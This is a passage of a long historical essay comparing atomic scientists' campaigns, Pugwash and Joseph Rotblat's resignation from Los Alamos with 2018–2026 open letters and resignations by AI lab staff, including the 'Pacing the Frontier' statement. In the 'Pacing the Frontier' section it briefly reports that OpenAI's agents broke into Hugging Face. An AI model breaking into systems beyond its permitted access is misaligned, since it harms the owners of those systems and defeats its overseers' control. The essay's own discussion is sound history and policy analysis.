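They organised so quickly because of the May-Johnson bill, which War Department lawyers had written and which reached Congress on 3 October. It would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission, let serving officers run the work, and threatened anyone who broke the secrecy rules with years in prison. Andrew May's House committee heard witnesses for one day. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed the bill, partly because they wanted some law in place soon. Many younger scientists were appalled,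 because they expected the Army to steer research towards weapons and thought the penalties would make it risky even to discuss ordinary physics. After they protested, May reopened the hearings for a second day, and Leo Szilard and the physicist Herbert Anderson testified against the bill.

Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965) is the standard history of what followed. The scientists opened a small office in Washington, explained fission to politicians, and allied themselves with unions, churches and women's groups. In December Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a new Senate committee on atomic energy, introduced a rival bill that gave control to five full-time civilian commissioners. In February 1946 news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened the Army's case, and the senators added a military committee to advise the commission. Truman signed the McMahon Act on 1 August.

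The scientists deserve much of the credit. May had been ready to send his bill forward after one day of testimony, and their protest delayed it for months, long enough for an alternative to appear. But they also had powerful allies. Officials close to Truman disliked how little control the May-Johnson bill gave the president, and senators did not want to leave such an important subject to a House committee.

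The Act was also only a partial victory for the scientists. They had won the argument for civilian control, but weapons work continued. The bomb factories, now run by civilians, had produced about 300 weapons by 1950. The Act kept strict secrecy rules and allowed the death penalty for some kinds of espionage. McMahon himself became one of the main lobbyists for the Super.

Their most lasting creation was a magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith published the first issue in Chicago in December 1945. In 1947 its editors put a clock on the cover, set at seven minutes to midnight, to show how close they thought the world was to catastrophe. Rabinowitch later described the aim as "scaring men into rationality". The historian Paul Boyer, in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), thinks this may have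 backfired, because frightened people can just as easily decide they need more bombs than the enemy has.

### The failure of international control

Many members of the federation saw civilian control at home as only a first step. They mainly wanted an international agreement to prevent the arms race that Franck's group had predicted.

The best technical plan was the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which Oppenheimer and four other consultants wrote for the State Department. They concluded that inspection alone would not work. If every country ran its own uranium mines and plants, inspectors would have to prove that no material had gone missing from any of them, and the engineers at each plant would know it better than the inspectors did.

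The consultants therefore proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium and carry out all the dangerous work. Countries could still use small reactors and materials that were hard to turn into bombs. This would make cheating much easier to recognise, since any government caught mining uranium or running a separation plant on its own would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have perhaps a year's warning before it had bombs, and they would still have plants on their own territory.

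Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch's version, of 14 June 1946, added punishments for violators and removed the great powers' right to veto them. Under it, the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic bombs and destroying existing ones first, then setting up controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

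Many of the scientists blamed Baruch. The original report might have had a slightly better chance, but in August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway doubts that a different American approach would have stopped Stalin from wanting one.

The scientists had campaigned for civilian control and international control of atomic energy with the same people, pamphlets and arguments. At home they could visit the senators who would vote, and those senators had to face voters the scientists had frightened. The scientists could not lobby Stalin, and Soviet physicists could not form a federation to do it for them. Civilian control also required the government only to change who ran the bomb programme, while international control would have required it to give up the bombs.

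### Russell, Einstein and the first Pugwash conference

Contact with Soviet scientists came a decade later, after hydrogen bombs had made the danger much greater. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat just outside the declared danger zone, and one of them died.

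The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote a statement in response and sent it to Albert Einstein, who signed it a week before his death in April 1955. Russell released it in London on 9 July with eleven signatures. Ten of the eleven signers had won or would later win a Nobel Prize. The signers came from both sides of the political divide and included the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist. Only one, Joseph Rotblat, had worked at Los Alamos, and he had left before the bomb was finished.

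The Russell-Einstein Manifesto urged governments to acknowledge that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle their disputes peacefully. "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest," it said. It argued that an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons would help but not be enough, since countries at war would build them again. It called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger, but did not ask them to refuse weapons work.

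Twenty-two people from ten countries met in July 1957 at the industrialist Cyrus Eaton's house in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Seven came from the United States, three each from the Soviet Union and Japan, two each from Britain and Canada, and one each from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. Several had helped to build the first bombs, including Szilard, Rabinowitch, Rotblat and Victor Weisskopf, who had been deputy head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos. They divided into three committees, on radiation hazards, arms control and the responsibilities of scientists. The radiation committee agreed on an estimate of how many cancers the fallout from past tests would cause, while governments were still disputing the danger.

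The rules of the Pugwash conferences were meant to let people think aloud. Participants spoke for themselves, not their governments. The sessions were private, and participants were not supposed to quote one another, though the group could issue a statement at the end. A Soviet physicist could therefore explore an idea that his government had not approved, although he had needed its permission to travel and would have to report when he got home.

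Those reports were also how the ideas spread. The organisers invited people whom officials listened to. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attended the Moscow conference in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later. Senior members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences could pass what they had heard to the party leadership. Unlike the federation, which had campaigned loudly in public, Pugwash depended on privacy and on its members' connections.

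### Did Pugwash influence the treaties?

Rotblat and the Pugwash conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Admirers often credit them with the 1963 test ban treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each superpower's defences against missiles.

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) makes the strongest case that contacts between Soviet and Western scientists, including those made through Pugwash, changed Soviet policy. Because the Soviet state was so centralised, outsiders found it hard to get an idea to the top, but few people could obstruct one once the leader had accepted it. Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) gives Pugwash a smaller part. In his account, a community of American experts worked out the theory of arms control around 1960, took it into government under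 Kennedy, and then passed it to their Soviet counterparts, partly through Pugwash.

Paul Rubinson is more sceptical. In *Redefining Science* (2016) he describes how the American state contained scientists' dissent. Officials listened to scientists who offered technical advice, but treated those who made moral arguments as outsiders or worse. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling, who had signed Russell's manifesto, collected signatures against nuclear testing from more than 9,000 scientists. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee summoned him and demanded to know who had helped him collect the signatures.

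The test ban gives both sides some support. Negotiators had been stuck for years on how to tell an underground test from an earthquake. In September 1962, Soviet and American scientists at a Pugwash conference in London suggested sealed automatic seismometers, or "black boxes", which would record tremors on a country's territory without foreign staff. In December, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering to accept three such stations and two or three inspections a year, so the scientists' idea had clearly reached the negotiations. But the Americans wanted more inspections, and the talks stalled. The two governments eventually left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspectors or black boxes.

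The treaty stopped most of the fallout, which was the harm the public minded most. It did not stop weapons development, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. That fits Rubinson's account well, since the government had granted the part of the scientists' request that required it to give up the least.

I'd be wrong to leave the ABM Treaty there, because the evidence of influence on it is better.

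The case against missile defence was unfamiliar at first. A country that can shoot down missiles might feel able to strike first, so its rival builds more missiles to get through, and both end up less safe. The American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann made this argument at a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, but their Soviet colleagues were unconvinced. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still telling President Johnson that defence was moral. Five years later his government signed a treaty that allowed each side only two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each.

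Soviet thinking on missile defence had plainly changed, and scientists had spent years arguing for the change. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Their own system around Moscow worked poorly, missiles with several warheads were making any defence easier to overwhelm, and they wanted to limit the American system that the US Senate had narrowly approved in 1969. The scientists probably helped Soviet officials see why a limit might be in their interest, though nobody can rule out that the officials would have reached that conclusion on their own.

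### Google and Project Maven

The first large protest by AI staff was against Google's contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. More than 4,000 people eventually signed, nearly 5 per cent of the company's staff, and about a dozen employees resigned.

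Google let the contract expire and published its AI Principles, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The company promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would keep working with the military in other areas. The employees had quickly won nearly everything they asked for. Pichai could grant the request on his own authority, the contract was small by Google's standards, and the company was competing hard for the kind of engineers who had signed.

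The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. In February 2025 Google removed from its principles the promise about weapons and surveillance that its employees had won, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Google's managers could withdraw the promise because it was company policy, unlike the law that the scientists won in 1946.

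### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The dispute returned in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk". Staff at two of Anthropic's competitors then published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided".

The signers asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to permit those two uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They did not ask either company to give up military work or stop training more capable models. The Decoder counted nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google early on, and the total later approached 1,000.

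The signers thought the Pentagon was telling each company that its rival was about to yield. They wrote that this tactic could work only if "none of us know where the others stand". A public letter is a sensible response to that problem, and to the similar one inside a company, where worried employees stay silent because everyone else seems calm. The signatures show employees that others share their concern, but the letter does not bind executives.

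After OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called its approach "safety theater", Fortune (2026) reported, while employees of rival companies signed a court filing in support of Anthropic. At Google, more than 100 AI staff had already written to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* quotes another group of workers who wanted Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's demands and disclose their contracts with immigration agencies.

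A later letter to Pichai went further, asking him to refuse classified military work altogether. More than 560 Google employees signed it, including over 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, at a time when Google was reportedly close to a classified deal. They argued that harmful uses could happen without employees' knowledge, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. Even if staff win a promise about how a customer may use a model, they can't check whether it is being kept when the work is classified.

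### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by employees of many rival frontier labs, came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signers wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems start to design their successors, they warned, progress might speed up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They argued that society may then need to gain time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

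Their one request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Such tools might include ways to check that a rival has slowed down, a problem the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants tried to solve for uranium.

The statement leaves out a lot, mostly on purpose. The signers did not call for a pause, ask any company to slow down at once, or mention extinction. They set no deadline, named no danger level at which slowing should begin, and promised nothing about their own work. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause. The statement also asked nothing of the companies, unlike the 2024 "Right to Warn"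 letter, which had asked companies to protect employees who criticised them.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the letter was right to call for preparation, because people who disagree about the size of the danger could all support it. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the signers were "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, someone would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. Both points seem fair. The mild wording brought in signatures that a stronger text would have lost, but it also let a government express agreement without doing much.

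Some of the signers' personal comments were far stronger than the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, said that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder". His comment is close to moral distress in Jameton's sense, because he seems to be good at work he would like to see slow down.

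### How many signed, and with whose approval

The GitHub user akrolsmir's copy of the launch-day list, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatures. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Thezvi reprints the researcher Andrew Trask's calculation of the share of each company's staff who had signed by the first evening.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers and approximate staff on LinkedIn |
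|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 of about 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 of about 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 of about 10,200 |

The figure for Google DeepMind is probably too high, because some signers work in other parts of Google. All three shares are also poor measures of how many people were worried. The counts date from the first day, and some worried employees may have avoided petitions or never seen the statement.

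Senior people signed at a much higher rate. Those who signed included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Thezvi noted that staff of Elon Musk's AI company were conspicuously absent.

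A junior researcher at Anthropic who signed in July 2026 was agreeing with the chief executive, whereas the younger scientists in 1945 had opposed the Army and their own most famous colleagues. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, did not give their names. They may have worried about future employers or strangers on the internet, or doubted that management's approval would last.

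Management's support got the signers a hearing, and Altman told reporters the next day that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. But it probably also limited what they could ask for. A company can comfortably endorse a request to the government that leaves its own plans alone, and OpenAI could endorse this one while also signing a Microsoft-led letter against restrictions on open-weight models. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, but open-weight models would make the pace of development harder to control, because anyone can download and modify them.

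### What governments have done since

The Trump administration was already intervening in AI when the statement appeared. It had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and delayed an OpenAI release, with few published rules. By contrast, the signers were asking it for a lasting international system to control the speed of research.

The companies moved first. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic in September, and that Altman said OpenAI was also cutting back, writing that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that other developers supported Amodei's call, while policymakers remained divided. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the July statement,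 which had stressed the pressure on every company not to slow down alone. That pressure may have been weaker than the signers thought, but the two leading American companies acted within weeks of each other, which put each at less of a disadvantage, and Amodei still warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

That month Trump played down the need for a slowdown, telling reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins." He later met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington, still within the month. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs.

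Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It added that the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced chips to China just before the meeting. On the same day, Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

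A channel for reporting incidents could be a useful start, since governments that want to limit a technology together need some way to talk about it. But it would not let either country check how fast the other's AI research was moving, which the signers had asked for help with. It is also hard to say how much the statement contributed, because the Hugging Face break-in, the companies' lobbying and growing public concern pushed the two governments in the same direction.

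### Who signed, what they asked for and whether they kept building

| Campaign | Who took part | Main request | Did they keep building? | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' movement, 1945–46 | About 3,000 scientists, many from the bomb project | Civilian control at home, then international control | Many returned to universities, and some later did weapons work | Civilian control became law; international control failed |
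| Russell-Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | 11 eminent intellectuals | Governments should renounce war | Most had never built weapons | Led to Pugwash, whose influence historians dispute |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Over 4,000 Google staff | Cancel a contract and never build warfare technology | Yes, on other products; about a dozen resigned | Contract lapsed; Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI staff | Refuse two military uses | Their letter did not commit them to stop | OpenAI made its own Pentagon deal |
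| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Over 1,300 lab staff, including chief executives | US support for tools to pace AI research | Their statement did not commit them to stop | US-China talks, but no known pacing system |

The clearest successes came when the people being asked could grant the request on their own without giving up too much. Congress could choose civilian control and keep all its bombs, and Google could do without Maven. Requests that depended on a rival government did much worse, however distinguished the signers were. "Pacing the Frontier" belongs with these harder requests, although Washington could take its first step, funding research into verification, on its own.

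Having organisers who kept working after the first publicity seems to have mattered more than the number of signatures. The federation and Pugwash both had such organisers. Eleven people signed Russell's manifesto, and it led to meetings that continued for decades, while nearly 1,000 signatories could not hold two companies to a common position. An open letter needs only a website, so its signers can easily go back to work with nobody responsible for following up.

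Signers who went back to work may still have been sincere. If no lab can safely slow down alone, a researcher who stops work achieves little, and one who stays may have more influence. But the argument is also convenient for people who want to stay anyway, and a petition that requires nothing of its signers can't show which of them would give anything up. Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, who was on the launch-day list, resigned less than two months later.

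## Leaving the work

Coxon's resignation stood out partly because few builders quit over what their work might do. Hundreds of scientists worked at Los Alamos during the war, but historians know of only one who left on moral grounds before the laboratory had finished a bomb, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat. There may have been others, since the Army made Rotblat give a false reason for leaving and could have done the same to them.

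Rotblat told his story in a 1985 essay, "Leaving the Bomb Project", part of which is available online as *Rotblat Account*. He was writing forty years after the events and may have remembered them as neater than they were, as Wilson and Feynman may have done. Later interviews and a biographer's research provide a partial check.

### Why Rotblat joined

In early 1939, while in Warsaw, Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled trying to put the idea out of his mind because he didn't think a scientist should make weapons of mass destruction. But he expected Hitler to invade Poland, and he feared that German scientists would have fewer scruples.

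That April Rotblat moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. He went back to Poland in August to fetch his wife, Tola, and asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on a bomb. Wertenstein found no mistake in the physics. *Remembering Joseph Rotblat*, a post by Lizka on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Wertenstein refused to advise him but said he would not do such work himself. Tola was recovering from appendicitis and could not travel, so Rotblat returned alone. Germany invaded Poland two days after he reached Liverpool.

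The invasion convinced Rotblat to work on the bomb. He reasoned that if Hitler got one, the Allies could stop him from using it only by having their own and threatening to retaliate. Rotblat proposed experiments to Chadwick that autumn, and in January 1944 he joined the British team at Los Alamos.

Rotblat's argument justified building a bomb only as long as Germany might build one, and it never justified dropping one on a country that had none. It could not apply after Germany's defeat, whereas the case for a demonstration that Wilson's meeting accepted in 1945 still could. Rotblat had also spent months working out his argument before he had a wartime laboratory, a team or an absorbing problem to lose.

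### What removed his reason

Rotblat began to doubt the German threat almost as soon as he arrived. The Americans had money, factories and safety from air raids, but they were still far from finishing the bomb, so it seemed unlikely that Germany could build one with less.

In March 1944 Rotblat was living with the Chadwicks when General Groves came to dinner and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat vouched for the meaning but not the exact words. He had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt "the sense of betrayal of an ally". Niels Bohr sometimes talked to Rotblat about his fear of an arms race.

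Rotblat was unhappy, but he kept working for several more months in case the Germans had found a shortcut. Then Chadwick told him that the Germans had given up. A writer for The New York Review of Books who had exchanged emails with Rotblat reported in a 2005 obituary note that he decided to leave because of this news, and that Groves's remark had shocked him but was not the deciding factor.

It is uncertain when Rotblat learned that Germany was not building a bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he was sure that Chadwick had told him in October. His interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, was surprised, because the Allied team investigating the German bomb effort had not yet found its proof by then. Chadwick may have heard earlier intelligence, or Rotblat may have misremembered the month. In either case, Rotblat left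 within about three months of learning that his reason for being there was gone.

His biographer is more cautious about the motive. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated than the moralistic account" in the essay, though "no less noble". Rotblat had a job to go to, because Chadwick saw advantages in having him back in Liverpool, where nobody else had as much experience with a cyclotron. He also had a private reason to be in Europe, having heard nothing from Tola for years. Neither circumstance disproves what he said about Germany, but both made it easier to act on, and a colleague with the same doubts but no post waiting for him might well have stayed.

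### The spy file and the cover story

Chadwick did not want a quarrel with the Americans, but he passed on Rotblat's request. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos showed Chadwick a thick dossier that portrayed Rotblat as a spy. Rotblat supposedly planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland, parachute in and hand over the secrets of the bomb.

The only true fact in the dossier was that Rotblat had been visiting someone in Santa Fe, for what he called a purely altruistic purpose. Chadwick had given permission, but the visits still broke a security rule. The agents had also invented conversations and dated them, and Rotblat could show that the dates were impossible.

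The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues, according to The New York Review of Books. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on a cover story that Rotblat was worried about his wife. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. A box containing all his research notes and letters vanished from the train between Washington and New York, and nobody ever found it.

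The official story was convincing because Rotblat really was worried about his wife, Tola, who did not survive the war. His colleagues gave him a farewell party, and the Army kept his example from them. He had worked in Robert Wilson's cyclotron group, and Wilson later said that leaving was not in the air when Germany surrendered. If Wilson heard only the official story, he thought Rotblat was going home to look for his wife and didn't know that a man from his own group had resigned on principle.

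Long after the threat of arrest had passed, Rotblat still kept quiet about his reasons for leaving. He disliked discussing them even while he was helping to run the Pugwash conferences, and he wrote the essay only after an editor at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* pressed him. Readers could still learn something about conscience from his decision, but it was too late to influence anyone at wartime Los Alamos.

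His career did not suffer at first. Chadwick put him in charge of rebuilding physics at Liverpool, and they planned a large new accelerator together. It suffered later, when he gave up nuclear physics altogether because he wanted to decide how people applied his work. In 1950 he moved to a London medical college to study the medical uses of radiation. Chadwick had warned him that he was close to election to the Royal Society but would never get in if he took the job. Brown writes that the society finally elected him at 86, after another veteran of the bomb project took up his case.

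### Why his colleagues stayed

Once Rotblat had announced that he was leaving, he was not allowed to discuss why other scientists stayed, so he relied on earlier conversations and much later ones. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists put off any debate about using the bomb until after the test. Some put it off until peace came, because they believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped when the German danger ended, but feared that saying so would hurt their careers.

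Rotblat thought all of these scientists had a social conscience but were a minority. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it.

His first three explanations are believable partly because they came from the people concerned. His claim about the majority is weaker, since he could not know what people who never raised the subject thought. Some may have thought it through and decided that the work was right, as Leona Marshall Libby did, while others may have had doubts and kept silent about them, as he did.

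These explanations also don't account for why Rotblat was different, because he was curious too and had a career to protect. Lizka suggests that he was helped by having reasoned about the bomb before joining, being a bit of an outsider, and having talked seriously with Bohr. Bohr's influence can't have been enough by itself, because Bohr talked to many of the younger physicists. Wilson remembered sitting on the floor among Bohr's awestruck listeners and finding much of the conversation playful. Rotblat thought he felt more responsible than most because, as far as he knew, he had started the British work.

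I find prior reasoning the most persuasive of these explanations because it accounts for the timing. Rotblat left when his condition for taking part no longer held, whereas Feynman had forgotten his. Lizka suggests writing down, before starting a project, what would make you leave it.

Rotblat was also freer to leave than many of the Americans. He answered to Chadwick, not Oppenheimer, and had a university to return to. Many of the younger technicians at Los Alamos were soldiers, who could not resign, and a young civilian who resigned might have been drafted.

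### Physicists who refused to join

A few physicists refused the work from the start. Lise Meitner, who had helped explain fission, was a refugee in Sweden when the British asked her to join their team. "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" she replied. The National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project* dates her refusal to 1942, while Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Lise Meitner* gives 1943. The later date is more likely, because the British did not send a team to Los Alamos until after Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to cooperate in August 1943.

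Franco Rasetti belonged to Enrico Fermi's group in Rome, which discovered in 1934 that slowing neutrons made them much better at causing nuclear reactions. In September 1942, when he was teaching in Quebec, the secret project in Montreal offered him a high position and a very good salary. He refused, although as an Italian he was officially an enemy alien and the job would have offered him protection. He stopped all his neutron research and became a leading expert on trilobites, which are extinct sea creatures.

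Refusing did not give him peace of mind. uniaktuell's *A nuclear explosion in the soul* describes his disgust after Hiroshima and a breakdown in 1973, when he was a patient in a Florence psychiatric hospital and obsessed with the bomb. It's hard to be sure what caused the breakdown of a man of 72, and the article's author also co-wrote an admiring book about him. Still, his distress makes sense, because refusing to help with the weapon could not undo the discovery of 1934.

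*In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb* (Watkins, 2011) adds the physicists Max Born and Leon Katz to the list of those who refused. Katz was not a pacifist, and he spent the war making naval guns more accurate. Born also advised his colleague Klaus Fuchs to stay out of the project, but Fuchs joined and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

Watkins argues that nobody could have built the bomb if every scientist had refused, and that the refusers were right because Germany never built one. The first claim is true but of little use to someone deciding alone, since the project went ahead without Meitner, Rasetti, Born and Katz. The second relies on hindsight, since none of them could know in 1942 that the German effort would fail. I think a better defence is that they did not want to help kill civilians, whatever Germany did, which was Born's own position.

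### Theodore Taylor's change of mind

The American physicist Theodore Taylor designed nuclear weapons at Los Alamos until 1956, and by his own account in *Support of Proposition One* (Taylor, 1994) he did it enthusiastically. He invented the most powerful pure fission bomb ever exploded. According to Sheff's *Theodore B. Taylor*, he was frustrated when he worked out that it would destroy most of Moscow but not all of it. He later spoke of the "intense exhilaration and sense of personal power" that came with the work.

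Ted Taylor left Los Alamos for reasons other than conscience and went to a private company to work on reactors and on a spacecraft to be propelled by nuclear explosions. In 1964 he moved to the Defense Department, where he ran the technical side of its research on the effects of nuclear weapons. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, in *Ted Taylor's Interview*, dates his change of mind to this period, when he began to see what his designs would really do. He spent most of the rest of his life working for disarmament.

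Taylor's doubts came about eight years after he had stopped designing bombs. As at wartime Los Alamos, absorption in the work may have kept doubts away, until he was looking at the damage bombs do instead of their design. If so, an employer who never moves people out of such work may never find out which of them would object.

His conversion came later than Rotblat's, so he knew far more about weapons. When he warned in the 1970s that terrorists could make a crude bomb from stolen nuclear material, officials could not easily dismiss him as uninformed. By then, however, the weapons he had designed were already in the arsenal. Builders who leave late can bring more knowledge to the public, but only after contributing more labour to the technology.

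### Leaving silently, leaving publicly and moving to safer work

A silent exit removes one person's labour from the project but has little other effect. It usually harms the leaver less than other ways of leaving, because it keeps friendships and references intact. If the leaver gives a false or vague reason, as Rotblat had to, managers can treat the departure as a private matter and colleagues learn nothing from it.

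When someone with inside knowledge resigns with a public statement, outsiders also learn that the person was worried enough to give up a job, which is more convincing than a worried remark from someone who gave up nothing. But a regulator learns much less from "I fear for the future" than from a description of a test that the company skipped. Confidentiality agreements may prevent people who leave from giving such details, and those who do speak risk their chances of working in the industry again.

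People who move to a safer part of the field keep using their skills. Rotblat's move to medical physics is a clear example, because nobody could use his research on radiation and mice to destroy a city. In AI, it is harder to tell which work is safer. Gold and colleagues point out that Anthropic began when worried employees left OpenAI to build AI more responsibly. Its founders may have made the industry more careful, but they also added a strong competitor to the race that had worried them. Moving into government or into testing other companies' models is less likely to add a competitor.

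### What ten departures do to a lab

Suppose a lab has 100 staff, 30 of whom are worried about its work. Ten of the worried staff resign, and the lab hires ten replacements from a wider pool in which 20 per cent are worried, so two of the new staff are worried too. The lab now has 22 worried staff instead of 30. It can build as much as before, but it has over a quarter fewer people who might object.

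The numbers in the table are invented, but they show that little of the loss comes from the replacements being less worried than the original staff.

| What happens | Worried staff out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 30 |
| Ten worried people leave, and 20% of their replacements are worried | 22 |
| Ten leave, and 30% of their replacements are worried | 23 |
| Ten leave, and all their replacements are worried | 30 |
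| Ten leave, 20% of their replacements are worried, and the departures worry 8 of the other 78 staff | 30 |

Even if the lab's new hires are as worried as its staff used to be, it ends up with 23 worried people. The number falls mostly because everyone who left was worried. If a third of the worried staff leave every year on the same terms, fewer than 12 will remain after three years.

Other assumptions would reverse the conclusion that leaving weakens caution. For example, the departures might change the minds of people who stay. About one in ten of the unworried staff would have to become worried to bring the number of worried staff back to 30. That is plausible if ten respected colleagues have just resigned and explained why, but unlikely if they leave silently.

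Resignations may also encourage the worried staff who remain to speak up. If one in ten of the original 30 spoke up, their manager heard from three people. With 22 left, about one in seven would have to speak up for the manager to hear from three again. But the people who resign may include the three who spoke up before, and then the manager will hear from nobody.

The example also depends on the worried staff staying worried. Some might instead have grown numb, as nurses seem to after repeated bad cases. If eight of the 30 would have stopped caring anyway, the lab would have ended up with 22 worried staff whether or not anyone resigned, and the ten who left would at least have kept their judgement.

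The effect of leaving also depends on what the departing staff did and how hard they are to replace. If ten posts stay empty for six months, the lab loses five person-years of work. If those ten people were training more powerful models, the loss slows the lab down, which a worried person may consider a gain. If they were testing models for dangerous abilities, the lab may go just as fast with fewer checks.

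People who leave a lab for a regulator or an independent evaluator may do more for caution there than they did inside, even though the lab is worse without them.

### Departures from Google and OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the technology's dangers. He said that Google had acted responsibly. Because he was famous and in his seventies, he could speak out at little risk to his career.

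In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned within hours of each other. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic within two weeks, while Sutskever founded a new company. OpenAI broke up their team. Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. In August he told *Fortune* that the number of staff working on long-term dangers had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

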